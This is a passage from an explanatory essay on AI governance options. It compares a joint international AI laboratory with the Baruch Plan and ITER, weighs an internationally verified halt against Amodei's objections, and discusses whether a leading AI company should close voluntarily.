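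The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for MAGIC. In it, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was in place. A country that is behind in AI might similarly refuse to stop its own work in exchange for a promised share in a laboratory that its rival dominates.

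MAGIC would also have no regulator above it unless its founders created one. Its member states could watch one another, but the same officials might be responsible for both the laboratory's success and its safety. ITER has a better arrangement, because its members agreed to obey the host country's nuclear regulator. Copying that for AI would require a host willing to say no to the other members and a regulator independent of the ministry promoting the project.

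### An international halt

Barnett and Scher think nobody should build more dangerous systems for now. They want governments to prepare an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development everywhere, and then use it. Governments would need to know where advanced chips are and what people are doing with them. Preparation takes years, which is a strong point in the plan's favour. If governments wait for a disaster before deciding how to verify a halt, they may not be able to stop in time.

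Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. He believes democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. If that lead were six months, a one-year pause in the United States alone would leave China six months ahead, assuming China kept up its pace.

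This is a good argument against a halt by one country, but Barnett and Scher propose an international halt. Governments could also prepare for a halt without committing to one, and the employees ask for some of the same tools in their statement. The White House has already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of a system for inspecting data centres.

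Amodei's September essay offers some unintended support for a longer stop. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that today's models are an almost endless source of insight. If so, researchers could do a lot of useful work without training more capable models.

Some experts told Nolan that an agreement could resemble nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two years later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. This suggests that rivals can halt together for a while, but that an informal halt is fragile.

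Large nuclear explosions are also easier to detect from abroad than training runs, which may look like any other heavy use of a data centre. An AI halt would probably need inspectors or monitoring devices inside data centres. Better algorithms could weaken the halt over time by letting developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

### Voluntary closure of one company

Some critics think a leading AI company should close without waiting for an agreement. If a company's leaders say their technology could end in catastrophe, giving up a fortune would be strong evidence that they mean it. Closing might persuade voters and legislators more than another written warning could. It would also remove one competitor. In the racing model with full enmity and no information about capabilities, going from five teams to four reduces the risk of disaster from 80% to 75%.

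However, the model treats all teams as alike. If the most careful company closed, those left might be more reckless on average. Competitors could hire its staff and take over its customers and chips. Uber's work on self-driving cars, for example, continued at Aurora after Uber stopped. A company that wanted its closure to slow the field would have to destroy its models instead of selling them, and it still couldn't stop its researchers from working elsewhere.

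Amodei argues that Anthropic does more good by staying, because its example leads other companies to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile, because Anthropic also encourages others to race by competing at the frontier, and the safety practices it spreads may be far too weak. He adds that a company can set an example without being in first place. Amodei agrees, but thinks a company has less influence when it is behind. Anthropic could therefore release its best models later than its rivals and keep some of its influence, which would cost it money, but much less than closing would.
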